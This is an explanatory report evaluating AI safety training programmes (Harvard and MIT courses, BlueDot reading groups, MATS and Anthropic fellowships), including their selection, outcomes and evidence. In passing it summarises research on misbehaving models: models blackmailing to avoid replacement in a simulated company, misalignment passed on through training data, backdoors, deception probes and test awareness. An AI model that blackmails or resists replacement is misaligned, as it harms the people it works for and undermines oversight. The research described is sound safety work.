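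The students fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Six months later, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed the whole phenomenon to LoRA. In one of its experiments, the effect disappeared when the added weights were switched off only at the tokens that mark a conversation's format. If that is right, the students found a side effect of a common shortcut, which is still worth knowing but is weaker evidence about how models learn in general. Training all the weights would have been the natural control.

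The number of models studied varies widely, mostly with the access a project needed. Groups that only prompted models and read the replies could include many. One tested five models on drafting civil complaints and found that between 5 and over 30 per cent of the cases the models cited did not exist. Another collected text from seven models and trained a classifier that identified the source model 89 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for guessing. A second group working on the same problem reached 90 per cent or more, but it had only two models to tell apart, so guessing would have given 50 per cent. Groups that altered weights or activations usually studied one model or one model family.

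Testing more models does not always make a result stronger. One group put 449 prompts to ten models and found that the geometry of a prompt's position among other texts predicts whether a model will make something up, with *p* below 0.001, which means chance is an unlikely explanation. But with thousands of answers, even a very weak relationship can reach that level, and the *p*-value doesn't show how many invented answers the method catches, which a developer would want to know. The delusions group reported the size of its effect, which is more useful. Its best remedy cut the rate at which models confirmed a user's delusions by 47 per cent.

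Students outside dedicated safety courses do similar work. A final project in MIT's general deep-learning course, *Does Inoculation Prompting Remove or Mask Emergent Misalignment?*, examined a defence in which developers openly ask for the bad behaviour during fine-tuning so that the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere. The students compared four versions of a model by measuring their activations and by trying to break them. The defence moved the model's activations away from misaligned traits but made the model easier to attack, so the activ
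measurements alone would have suggested that the defence worked.

### Who has checked the work?

Outsiders can learn little from a course grade, because they do not know what the teaching fellow looked at. Harvard tried to get its students a wider audience by encouraging them to write for LessWrong, an online forum that many AI safety researchers read. They published eleven posts there, mostly about their weekly experiments, which gave them something to show an employer. None of these posts scored above 15 points, while Barak's own reflections on the course scored 109. None received a comment either, so the students got no criticism from posting there.

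Submission to a conference would subject the work to peer review. Northeastern University names NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML as targets for its course teams' papers, but its course page lists no submissions.

The University of Amsterdam found a form of outside review better suited to coursework. Its graduate course FACT-AI covers fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency in AI, which all count as AI safety on the broad definition. Groups of students reproduce algorithms from papers at leading conferences. In the course's second year, the teachers encouraged groups to enter the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which invites researchers to repeat published work and sends their reports to reviewers. In *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Lucic and colleagues (2022) say that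 the journal ReScience published nine of the course's reports.

One year of Amsterdam's course produced nine reviewed publications, a better record than Harvard's so far. Amsterdam achieved this without asking more of its students, because they wrote replications. Reviewers of a replication check whether the students repeated the work competently and described honestly what happened. A beginner can manage that in a term, whereas reviewers at a major conference expect a new result.

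### Should universities check other people's results?

Roy Rinberg, the head teaching fellow for Harvard's 2025 course, thinks this kind of checking is a good role for universities across the field. Many AI safety papers essentially report that somebody tried something and it worked. Rinberg considers such papers valuable, but they often leave out when the method fails and how narrow the claim is. Academic researchers can take a promising result and keep testing it until they find where it fails.

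Several of the Harvard projects did this. One group examined how often a model's written reasoning leaves out a hint that influenced its answer. The model often left out simple wrong hints, but it was more likely to mention hints that took several steps to work through. Testing only the simple hints would have made the problem look more uniform than it is. Another group stress-tested persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery. Researchers have proposed using them to control behaviour. The group found that training a model on one trait affected similar traits more strongly, as the geometry would suggest, but there were enough unexpected results to make simple control doubtful.

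The main objection is that students mostly work on small models, and their findings may not hold for the large models that people worry about. The students' own results lend this some support. A group that attacked the Gemma 3 family of models found that versions with one to four billion parameters were vulnerable, while those with twelve billion or more resisted. If the group had tested only the smaller versions, it would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger ones. Another group reported that the ability to deceive increases with size. If so, a reassuring test on a small model is not good evidence that a larger one is safe.

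However, the number of corrupt documents needed for a backdoor hardly changed between OATML's smallest model and its largest. There is no general rule about which findings carry over to larger models, so students should repeat an experiment on at least two or three sizes of model before making claims about a bigger one. This is often possible with open-weight families such as Gemma.

The objection also matters more for some conclusions than for others. If a paper claims that an effect occurs in language models generally, one small model without it is a counterexample. If the claim concerns Claude Opus 4, Llama's failure to pick an injected concept from a list does not refute it, and at most shows that the ability is not universal. Criticism of the experiment itself does not depend on model size in the same way. Asking a model whether the Earth is flat while injecting a concept is a sensible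 control at any size, so Anthropic can use it on its largest model even if a student thought of it while working on one with eight billion parameters.

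## What do reading groups contribute?

Unlike Harvard's research course, which admitted students who had already reproduced a published experiment, reading groups take people who could not yet do that, and MIT's requires no background. Members meet every week to discuss papers, essays and videos with a more knowledgeable facilitator. By 2024 there were about 70 AI safety groups at universities, according to *AI Safety University Organizing*, which collects the opinions of organisers from 13 of them. Many student groups call their introductory reading group a "fellowship", although it involves no research or mentor.

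### How a group runs

Most of those organisers thought AGI Safety Fundamentals, the curriculum Richard Ngo wrote in 2021, was a strong basis for their own. In the version Ngo published late that year, participants joined groups of four to six people with similar knowledge of machine learning. They read for an hour or two each week, then met a facilitator online for an hour and a half. The early weeks covered why advanced AI might be dangerous, and the later ones covered proposed solutions. After eight weeks, participants had several more weeks to work on a project.

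Ngo mostly chose existing readings, partly for lack of time to write new ones. This turned out to be an advantage. RAISE, an earlier attempt at an AI safety course, had produced its own material and failed, and one of the people behind it later concluded that the choice between existing and new material was the main difference between the two courses.

The course now belongs to BlueDot Impact, which grew out of the Cambridge group. Applicants must lead a mock discussion before BlueDot hires them as facilitators. Facilitators work from prepared activities, such as having participants explain a technique to one another in pairs. BlueDot revises the activities so often that *Template Session Plans* (2024) advises facilitators to copy them only just before a session. According to BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety*, the current course takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks, in groups of about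 eight.

Some student groups have moved the reading into the meeting itself. When Harvard's group assigned the readings as homework in spring 2022, its organisers suspected that people were rushing through them beforehand. The Harvard and MIT groups then lengthened the meeting to two hours and did all the reading there. In the format that *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* describes, everyone reads a printed text in silence, discusses it, and goes on to the next one. Slower readers took about one and a half times as long as faster ones, who could start on optional texts while they waited. The organisers thought that both comprehension and discussion improved. At a workshop in 2024, organisers voted nine to two for reading during the session.

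MIT still uses this format. In autumn 2026, its sections had about ten members and two facilitators, and the group provided dinner (MIT AI Alignment, *Get Involved*). The online summer version had about six members and one facilitator. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, the student group at the University of Virginia, offered separate introductory programmes on AI safety and AI policy in autumn 2026.

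Some courses end with a project. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, runs an online course called AI Safety, Ethics, and Society (AISES), in which participants spend the last four weeks on one. AISES's *Featured Projects* lists eight winners and honourable mentions from spring and summer 2025. They include a method for detecting attacks that hijack groups of AI agents, a forecast of how far China will centralise its computing power, and an essay on whether AI systems reason. The subjects vary a lot, but the list leaves out projects that won nothing, so it doesn't show what an average participant can do in four weeks.

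BlueDot has made the project a separate programme, the Project Sprint, which people can apply to after the course. Projects listed in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) include a reproduction of a study of AI persuasion and a test of probes on Indonesian text. These resemble Harvard's midterm mini-projects.

Student groups have been less successful with research. Organisers reported mixed success at best when they ran projects themselves, and many preferred to send members to mentored programmes such as SPAR and MATS. Getting members to do even small exercises can be difficult. At the University of Buenos Aires, most members did the reading at home but almost nobody did the exercises.

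### How quickly the syllabus changes

In Ngo's 2021 curriculum, interpretability shared a week with mathematical work on how an AI system relates to its environment. Its main reading was "Zoom In", a 2020 paper about the internal structure of image-recognition networks. A little over three years later, the student-group syllabus *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025) gave interpretability its own week, but "Zoom In" was still the first reading. The other two core papers were from 2022 and 2023.

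MIT's syllabus has changed much faster. In spring 2026, MIT AI Alignment listed the topics of its interpretability week as attribution graphs (diagrams of the internal steps that led a model to a particular output), linear probes, tests of what models can do and tend to do, and alignment auditing. One term later, the group had added natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into ordinary sentences, and evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. The translated activations can reveal that a model has recognised a test even when its answer does not mention the test.

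MIT AI Alignment changed the emphasis but kept the older material on testing in *Week 6*, its detailed plan for that summer's session. The plan listed the 2022 and 2023 papers from the spring 2025 syllabus as further reading. Newcomers at MIT therefore started with methods that researchers were using at the time, while those in the 2025 group started with the work that led to those methods.

When a reading group covers results that are only a few months old, outsiders have had little time to check them. Many of the newest results also come from the companies that build the models. MIT's plan lists Anthropic as the source of 11 of its 23 optional readings. A beginner can finish the eight weeks with a good idea of what one company is working on but a weaker sense of which findings will last.

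### How many people finish, and what they do next

BlueDot has the best figures on completion. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reports that 67 per cent of participants attended the eighth session. Half submitted a project, and BlueDot's judges rated 56 per cent of those projects as high quality, so 28 per cent of participants produced a high-quality project, up from 15 per cent in the previous round, in March. Jones thinks the improvement may have come from keeping people in the same group for the project, giving them templates, and checking on their progress. Jones does not say how many people took the course.

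Jones reports that most participants could recall the gist of the main techniques but did less well at critical thinking, writing and telling good research ideas from bad ones, skills that hiring managers often told BlueDot applicants lacked. On research ideas, most people went from "poor" to "okay", which is about as much as anyone could expect from a project of around 20 hours. The interpretability session received the highest ratings for its readings but also the most complaints, because several people found the material too hard.

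The most useful figures on careers come from BlueDot's 2022 course, which accepted 342 of 450 applicants. Of those accepted, 18 were already working on AI safety. About two years later, staff searched for all 342 online and surveyed them, and found 123 (36 per cent) working on AI safety roughly full time. BlueDot estimated that 20 of the 123, or 6 per cent of those accepted, would not have been in the field without the course. The other 85 newcomers had already wanted to enter the field, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them do so sooner or in better jobs.

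The best available estimate is that the course brought 20 people into the field, but this relies on applicants' stated plans and their later opinions of the course. It may be too high, because the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could have drawn some of them in anyway. Even so, 6 per cent would be a respectable result for a part-time course that cost £440 per student.

BlueDot's more recent claims are harder to assess. It says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that "100s" of them now work on making AI go well. It has also advertised that 25 per cent of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, points out that BlueDot does not define such a role or give a denominator. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500 people. In October 2026 Dewi Erwan, a BlueDot co-founder, estimated that two to three thousand people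 were working full time on making AI go well, so the 25 per cent must refer to a smaller group of graduates or a much wider range of jobs.

Harvard's group asked its members how seriously they were considering a career in AI safety. The average answer rose from 4.7 before the programme to 7.4 afterwards, apparently on a ten-point scale. However, about 40 per cent of members dropped out, and only about 65 per cent answered the final survey. If that means 65 per cent of those who stayed, the second average covers only 39 per cent of the people who started. The average could have risen without anyone changing their mind, if that 39 per cent had averaged 7.4 from the start and everyone else about 3. The organisers say selection probably explains part of the increase.

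MIT AI Alignment counts 43 papers by its members and alumni. It has more than 300 active members, but the papers also include work by an unstated number of former members, so these figures can't give a reliable number of papers per member. Some members had also done safety research before they joined. For them, the main benefits are probably access to the office, free compute and other members, which is open to people who have finished the reading group or have equivalent experience.

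### From a student group to a research project

In September 2025 Jay Chooi was in the final year of a computer science and mathematics degree at Harvard and was helping run the AI Safety Student Team, which organises Harvard's reading groups. Chooi then took CS 2881R, Barak's research course, and by the end of term had co-written the project on subliminal learning described in the previous section.

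In their notes on the first lecture, Chooi, Siwek and Wang gave their reasons for taking the course. Chooi, who helped to run an introductory programme, liked Barak's views on AI safety and hoped to learn about threats "that I may have overlooked".

Atticus Wang, who also worked on the subliminal learning project, was studying pure mathematics at MIT and became interested in AI safety after seeing how quickly AI was improving at competition problems. Wang's account does not mention a reading group, so joining one is apparently not a requirement for this kind of work. Chooi's reading group may still have made Chooi more likely to apply for the course, or better prepared for it, but Chooi does not say so.

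### Do the groups teach people to agree?

Critics worry that reading groups attract people who already believe AI could cause a catastrophe and then give them little reason to doubt it. The way groups recruit partly supports this concern. The Virginia group's home page opens with "The Case for AI Safety", which warns of existential risks. At the 2024 workshop, nine organisers agreed that advertising should mention catastrophic risk explicitly, with half a vote against, and they voted nine to three against choosing participants for talent over motivation. Oxford's group went further by scheduling its research projects after the reading group, so that students who only wanted research experience would drop out first.

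If a reading group mainly cares about catastrophic risk, it is more honest to say so in the advertisement than to let people find out after they join. But a group that selects for motivation will have fewer members inclined to argue.

How meetings are run may matter more. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, written by someone sympathetic to the groups, describes participants who skim the readings, defer to the facilitator, and leave believing conclusions they could not defend. The essay recommends asking someone to summarise each argument, checking that members can argue both for and against it, and inviting disagreement. Reading during the meeting also helps, because people can challenge a text more easily when they have just read it.

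At BlueDot, Jones found that participants often failed to grasp how serious catastrophic risks could be, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot wanted them to work on. Jones planned to make this clearer in the next round. The course did not convince everyone, but BlueDot regarded it as a failure when participants came away unconvinced, which is what the critics object to.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* makes the broader criticism that people in AI safety form a community in which recruitment and research reinforce each other. It opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group and ends up at a technology company. The student is only an illustration, since the paper examines online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prizes, but not reading groups.

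Some researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle language, complain more specifically that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream academic work and reinvent existing methods, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. A short reading list could easily contribute to this, particularly if many groups use the same one. In spring 2025, the eight-week *Technical Fellowship* run by CAIAC, the student group at Columbia, covered interpretability, human feedback and agents that learn the wrong goal, all of which were also in the other student syllabus from that term. Organisers disagree about whether this is a problem. At the workshop, six and a half votes favoured leaving the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum mostly alone and six opposed it.

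The reading list sometimes changes in response to criticism. In 2021 a former participant complained that the readings on AI systems' goals assumed advanced AI would have large-scale goals, and Ngo replaced one of them with a report that examined whether it would. MIT's interpretability week now includes an argument by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, that interpretability will never reliably catch a deceptive AI. Members are supposed to come away able to make the strongest case for either side.

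Organisers also look for people outside their usual circles. They voted 8 to 0.5 in favour of working with AI ethics clubs, but were wary of running joint introductory programmes with groups that had a very different focus. In Buenos Aires, a physics professor came to the group to learn about reducing bias in her research and became a regular member.

These are real improvements, but Nanda disagrees with other safety researchers about methods, not about whether the field's central worry is justified. A better test of a syllabus is whether it includes someone who rejects that worry. Harvard's research course did so in its first week, when students read Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that AI is a "normal technology", which society will adopt slowly and can manage by familiar means, alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves to superhuman ability within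 about five years. Any reading group could assign the same pair. UC Berkeley's faculty-led interpretability group adds perspectives from other disciplines by recruiting people from philosophy, statistics and cognitive science and spending its second week on neuroscience.

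## What do fellowships add, and what research have they produced?

A fellowship such as MATS most obviously gives participants more time than a reading group or a course. MATS fellows normally work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, a total of 480 hours. A Harvard student who spent the class average of five and a half hours a week outside lectures would need more than a year and a half to match that.

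### How MATS works

MATS divides its fellows into streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that summer's round was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and frequent messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who tracks their progress, helps when they are stuck and assists with grant applications. This leaves more of the mentor's hour for research. Fellows usually hand in a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

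How a fellow gets a topic depends on the stream. The "megastream" is a large group of mentors who share one application. It opens with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows spend about a week trying out the ones they like and then state their preferences. From the second week they work under whoever pitched their project. In a stream on cybersecurity tests, mentors assign the direction and fellows decide how to pursue it. Abram Demski, whose stream studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system, talks through possible topics with fellows and aims to settle on one by the second week.

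Most fellows work in shared offices in Berkeley, and some in London. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, work in its own offices. They spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work, which would be hard for a student taking three other courses.

About two weeks after the 12-week main programme, MATS fellows can start a funded extension of 6 to 12 months with continued mentoring. About 80 per cent of those who apply for the extension get it, and in its call for the summer 2026 round MATS reported that roughly three quarters of all fellows stayed on. Most fellows therefore spend between nine and fifteen months in MATS. Many finish their papers during the extension, so these papers don't compare well with those from a one-term course.

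### How MATS chose 120 people from 2,200

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round, the first in which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of leaving review to each stream. An unsigned analysis that appears to be MATS's own describes the procedure. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest against written criteria, and about 600 went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked their applicants, and about 120 people received offers, or 5.5 per cent of all applicants.

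For the empirical track, whose fellows run experiments on AI models, the score that decided who reached the mentors was

0.50*R* + 0.35*T* + 0.15*S*,

where *R* stands for research skills, *T* for technical execution and *S* for soft skills. Half of *T* came from machine-learning engineering, 30 per cent from software engineering and 20 per cent from mathematics. MATS also multiplied *R* by 1 if an applicant's experience matched the chosen streams directly, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was distant.

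The multiplier has a large effect on an applicant's score. If each part has a maximum of 10, an applicant with full marks throughout scores 10 with directly relevant experience but only 8 with distant experience. Mathematics can contribute at most 0.7 points, so an outstanding mathematician from an unrelated field would lose far more for being an outsider than they could gain for the mathematics. MATS advertises for people whom the usual routes overlook, but its formula makes it harder for some of them to reach a mentor. There is a practical reason to favor relevant experience, since someone who already knows the methods can start on the project in the first week. A mathematician could apply to the theory track instead.

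Neel Nanda's stream uses a slower and probably more reliable test. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) announced that about 32 applicants would spend five weeks in an online exploration phase, and about eight of them would continue to the 12 weeks in person. Nanda can therefore judge people on research they have done under his supervision, which he cannot see from an application form. The drawback is that about 24 people spend five weeks without getting a place in his stream, though they get some training, and another mentor, Arthur Conmy, interviews people Nanda does not take.

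### What has come out of it

In its call for the summer 2026 round, MATS reported 446 fellows since it began, more than 150 papers and more than 7,400 citations. When recruiting for winter 2027, it reported 631 alumni, more than 215 publications and more than 17,000 citations. Both sets of figures give about one paper for every three people. More than a third of fellows may have published, since several can share a paper. The ratio also includes fellows who work on policy and recent fellows who have had little time to finish a paper.

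A few successful papers account for much of MATS's citation total, as is normal in research. In the earlier call, MATS gave its h-index as 37, meaning that 37 of its papers had at least 37 citations each, while more than a hundred others had 37 or fewer. Citations are a better measure of how useful other researchers found a paper than of whether its result was right.

One of the best-known results is the refusal direction that Andy Arditi and colleagues found in chat models. Arditi did this work in Nanda's MATS stream in the winter of 2023–24, and the paper appeared in June 2024, after the main programme had ended. So MATS hosted the project from early on, probably including most of the experiments.

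Subliminal learning came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which the company started in early 2025. The fellows found that one model can pass a harmless trait, such as a preference for owls, to another, and that misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way, even after strict filtering of the data. This happens only if both models derive from the same base model. A developer who trains a new model on an older relative's output could therefore pass on a fault that is invisible in the text. Anthropic credits the project to Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others, with Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans among the mentors. Evans also co-wrote the paper on emergent misalignment, so the fellows joined a line of research that had already produced surprising results about fine-tuning.

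Two other fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, worked on open-source tools that produce attribution graphs. A researcher can look at a graph, guess what one of its features does, then change that feature's value and check whether the output changes as expected. The project's mentors, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, study these methods at Anthropic. The fellowship's contribution was to let people outside Anthropic use the method on open models.

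University students soon took up both pieces of work. Harvard students had built a final project on subliminal learning by December 2025, and MIT's reading group had added attribution graphs to its syllabus by the following spring. Harvard's project on persona vectors also tested a technique that Anthropic lists among its fellows' work. Much of the research that students replicate in courses therefore comes from people who were newcomers a year or two earlier. Student replication is more useful for this research because fellows have only a few months to finish and may not have time to find out where their results don't hold.

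### Working inside a company's programme

Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and is meant to produce a public result, usually a paper. As in the megastream, mentors pitch ideas and fellows choose among them. Fellows mostly use open models, or commercial ones through public interfaces, so they don't need access to the company's internal systems. Participants in the rounds that began in May and July 2026 received $3,850 a week. MATS offers $6,400 a month for winter 2027, but also covers housing, meals and travel. Anthropic could not sponsor visas for those rounds, but MATS can arrange them for fellows coming to the United States.

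By autumn 2026 more than 200 people had taken part, and Anthropic reported that over 65 per cent had published work from their fellowship. In its earlier call for the May and July rounds, it had said that over 80 per cent produced papers. The later figure may be lower because it counts only published work, or because it includes people who had only just finished, so it does not necessarily reflect a fall in standards.

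The fellows' work covers more than interpretability. One group put 16 leading models in a simulated company where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. Another project, by Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, built agents that look for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agents found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million and two previously unknown flaws. Anthropic concluded that profitable attacks without human guidance are now technically feasible. The $4.6 million doesn't account for the cost of running the agents, so it isn't a measure of profit.

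Anthropic chose these examples to advertise, and a typical project is likely to be less striking. Still, it would be hard to name a university course whose best projects have had as much influence. Anthropic also uses the fellowship to hire. It asks applicants to be interested in a job there, and more than 35 per cent of past fellows went on to work full time on AI safety at the company.

Anthropic has since extended the idea in two ways. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice for engineering students at the University of Southern California, lists tracks in reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems performance as well as safety and security, starting in January 2027. People trained in reinforcement learning or systems performance can work on making models more capable as easily as on making them safer, so future fellows should not all be counted as new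 safety researchers. The company has also opened a residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to change fields. It lasts six weeks to six months and pays at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000.

### Programmes that take more people

Other organisations reach more newcomers by asking less of each participant, each mentor, or both.

| Programme | Time | Place | Who chooses the topic | Latest size or date |
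|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks full time, often followed by 6–12 months | Berkeley or London | Mentor, often together with the fellow | 120 fellows, summer 2026 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months full time | Berkeley, London or remote | Fellow, from mentors' pitches | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 |
| SPAR | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | Remote | Mentor | More than 130 projects, spring 2026 |
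| AI Safety Camp | 3 months, 10 hours a week | Online | Project lead | 27 projects, early 2026 |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks full time | London | Set curriculum | Ninth round, October–November 2026 |
| Apart Research sprint | One weekend | Online | Team, within a set theme | 11–13 December 2026 |

SPAR is the closest to MATS in design. Its mentees work part time and remotely, so they can keep a job or stay on their degree course. The spring round ran from 16 February to 16 May 2026, which gives a mentee about 65 to 260 hours. That is at most a little over half the time a MATS fellow has before the extension. Kairos, which runs SPAR, reports that 309 mentees worked on 80 projects in autumn 2025.

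SPAR can offer so many projects partly because it looks for mentors with only about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS scholar, so someone who finishes MATS can supervise newcomers soon afterwards. Mentors can give as little as two hours a week. Applicants still prefer well-known mentors. In autumn 2025 the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five, so SPAR advises people to apply to several projects and to consider the less competitive ones. That seems sensible, since a beginner may learn more from a little-known mentor with time to help than from a famous, busy one.

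AI Safety Camp goes further and runs projects without established mentors if necessary. Anyone with some research experience and an idea can apply to lead a project. The organisers help develop the plan, and the leader then chooses and guides a team, according to the camp's invitation to project leads. The 2026 edition had 27 projects and asked for ten hours a week, according to *AI Safety Camp 11*, an online event listing by Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker. A former participant, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, defended the design by arguing that the supply of experienced mentors is one of the main bottlenecks in training new researchers, and said that MATS could not have replaced the camp for them.

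The 2025 camp's results show what can happen when supervision varies this much. A team of four began work in January on probes that detect deception in language models and submitted a workshop paper by mid-February. They found that simple probes did about as well as asking another language model to judge. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reached a similar result at the same time, which gives the finding some outside support. Another team found that GPT-2 relies on punctuation marks across several of its layers, a DeepSeek model in only one, and Gemma in none. Either team might have drawn a misleading general conclusion from one model, and the second avoided this by testing three.

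Other teams produced less. A group of 23 people studied how a network predicts the next value in a series of numbers, and finished with preliminary results. Another group investigated what is missed by sparse autoencoders, which are tools meant to split a network's activations into separate, understandable features. The part of the activations they fail to reconstruct may contain something important. One of the group's experiments produced a promising explanation and another was inconclusive. Some camp projects were not research. One team handed out flyers about AI risk in San Francisco several days a week for three months. Such projects are a legitimate choice for a camp that funds no single agenda, but they make the number of projects a poor measure of how much research the camp produces.

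ARENA teaches engineering first and leaves research for later. Its ninth round ran in London from 5 October to 6 November 2026, with an optional first week on the basics of neural networks. ARENA reports that former participants have gone on to MATS and to engineering jobs at safety organisations. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) notes that ARENA pays for travel, accommodation and meals, and publishes its whole curriculum. A disciplined person could therefore learn the same skills at home, but would miss the company of other learners and having someone to ask when the code does not run.

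At the other extreme, Apart Research runs sprints that last a weekend. Its *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), due to start on 11 December, is about how to tell whether an AI agent involved in an incident is acting alone or under human direction. One suggested clue is that an agent working alone may act at regular scheduled intervals, while one that takes orders tends to act shortly after a person has had time to read and reply. In a weekend, a team could simulate both kinds of agent and check whether a simple detector separates them, but not learn whether the detector works on a real agent whose owner is trying to hide. Apart invites selected teams to continue in its own fellowship, where they would have time to investigate that. It also offers $8,000 in prizes, but the chance to continue may matter more to someone who wants to become a researcher.

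### What a course would struggle to match

A well-run course could give students some of what these programmes offer. Northeastern's teams had a laboratory member with them all term, which is closer supervision than many SPAR mentees get. Full-time work is harder to copy. A MATS fellow whose experiment fails on Monday can fix the code, rerun it and discuss the result by Wednesday. A student may not return to the problem until the following week, and a few such delays use up the term. The difference should matter most for projects that need many rounds of trial and error, as most new research does.

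Fellows also benefit from their mentor's own research. Harvard's students could choose any question, but they had to work out from published papers whether it was worth asking. Fellows in the megastream hear which questions researchers want answered now, often before anything on the subject has been published. The mentor can use the result if the project goes well, so they have a reason to follow the project closely that a teaching fellow with 15 other students lacks.

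The mentor can also recommend the fellow for a job. University supervisors write references too, but an Anthropic researcher who has watched someone work full time for months can tell colleagues directly whether to hire them. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 21 respondents named a mentor's reference as one way the programme had helped them.

### The price of close supervision

All this depends on senior researchers' time. Spending one hour a week with each of 120 fellows for 12 weeks takes 1,440 hours, not counting time for reading drafts and answering messages. MATS had 100 mentors for those fellows, while Harvard had four teaching fellows for 65 students. To double in size at the same ratio, MATS would need another 100 mentors, most of whom have their own research to do. It has instead started to run three rounds a year, beginning with a ten-week round in autumn 2026, which it announced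 that spring. This makes fuller use of the offices and staff, but it still requires new mentors or more time from the existing ones.

Fellowship places are scarce. Larkin cites estimated admission rates of 3 to 10 per cent for the selective full-time programmes, about 20 per cent for the part-time remote ones, and about 1.6 per cent for the Anthropic Fellows. MATS estimates that its first application form takes an hour or two, so the roughly 2,080 people who did not get offers for summer 2026 may have spent 2,000 to 4,000 hours on that form alone. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes several months of mostly unsuccessful applications in AI safety, reading about one mentor and one project after another. Some of this reading is useful preparation, but it is a slow way to learn about a field.

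Mentors' limited time also affects whom they choose. Conmy tells applicants that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch how to work fast. This preference is reasonable given that he has about an hour a week to give, and it favours people who have learned to do research elsewhere. Courses and programmes like ARENA therefore provide some of the training that fellowships would otherwise need to provide.

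The mentors' influence over topics is harder to judge. Mentors steer beginners away from questions that are hopeless or already answered, which probably explains why so many projects end in a paper. But choosing a good question is a large part of a researcher's job, and fellows who pick from a list of pitches get less practice at it than the Harvard students, most of whom found their own questions. MATS intends fellows to become more independent as the programme goes on, and the extension gives them time to do so. Still, if the same few dozen researchers keep pitching the projects, newcomers will mostly work on what those researchers already think is important, and someone with a very different idea may do better to lead a team at AI Safety Camp.

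## Do these programmes make researchers, or only select them?

A fellowship that admits one applicant in eighteen, as MATS did in summer 2026, would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. Suppose that 80 of a programme's 100 fellows are working on AI safety two years later, and that 70 of them would have got there without it. The programme's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference it made, is then ten people. The other 70 are a selection effect, because the programme picked people who were going to do this work anyway. Alumni records can supply the figure of 80, but estimating the 70 requires finding out what happened to similar people who did not take part.

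*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters) reviews the published material of 17 programmes, including MATS, SPAR, ARENA, BlueDot Impact and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had followed up rejected applicants or reported any other comparison group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. All 17 score their applicants, keep their contact details and reject most of them, so they already have much of what they would need to compare participants with rejected applicants.

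A fellow who would not have entered the field without a programme may still add nothing to it, if they take a job that someone equally good would have filled. Thomas-Walters found no programme with evidence on whether this happens. It matters most if junior researchers are plentiful, which they may be. Weronika Żurek, whose review Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, and thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers.

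Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that the fellowship mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, including people who would have arrived eventually. That is a sensible aim, but measuring the gain in speed also requires a counterfactual, at least a rough estimate of when the fellows would otherwise have arrived.

### What alumni told MATS in 2024

MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46 per cent) replied. Of those who replied, 49 per cent had a job or internship in alignment or control and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, 78 per cent in all. Independent research can mean a funded project with collaborators or a stopgap between applications. One respondent had been applying for AI safety posts for years and now found living on short-term grants too stressful.

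If 72 people are 46 per cent of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni. The survey found 56 of them in the field and heard nothing from 85. If *s* of those 85 were also in the field, the true share was

(56 + *s*) / 157.

The share of MATS alumni in the field would be 36 per cent if none of the 85 who didn't answer the survey were in it, and 90 per cent if all of them were. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share is probably below the 78 per cent found among respondents. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, the share would be 57 per cent. MATS could narrow the range without another survey by looking people up online, as BlueDot did for everyone on its 2022 course.

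Even an exact figure would not measure what MATS achieved. BlueDot credited its course with bringing in only about a sixth of the participants it found working in the field.

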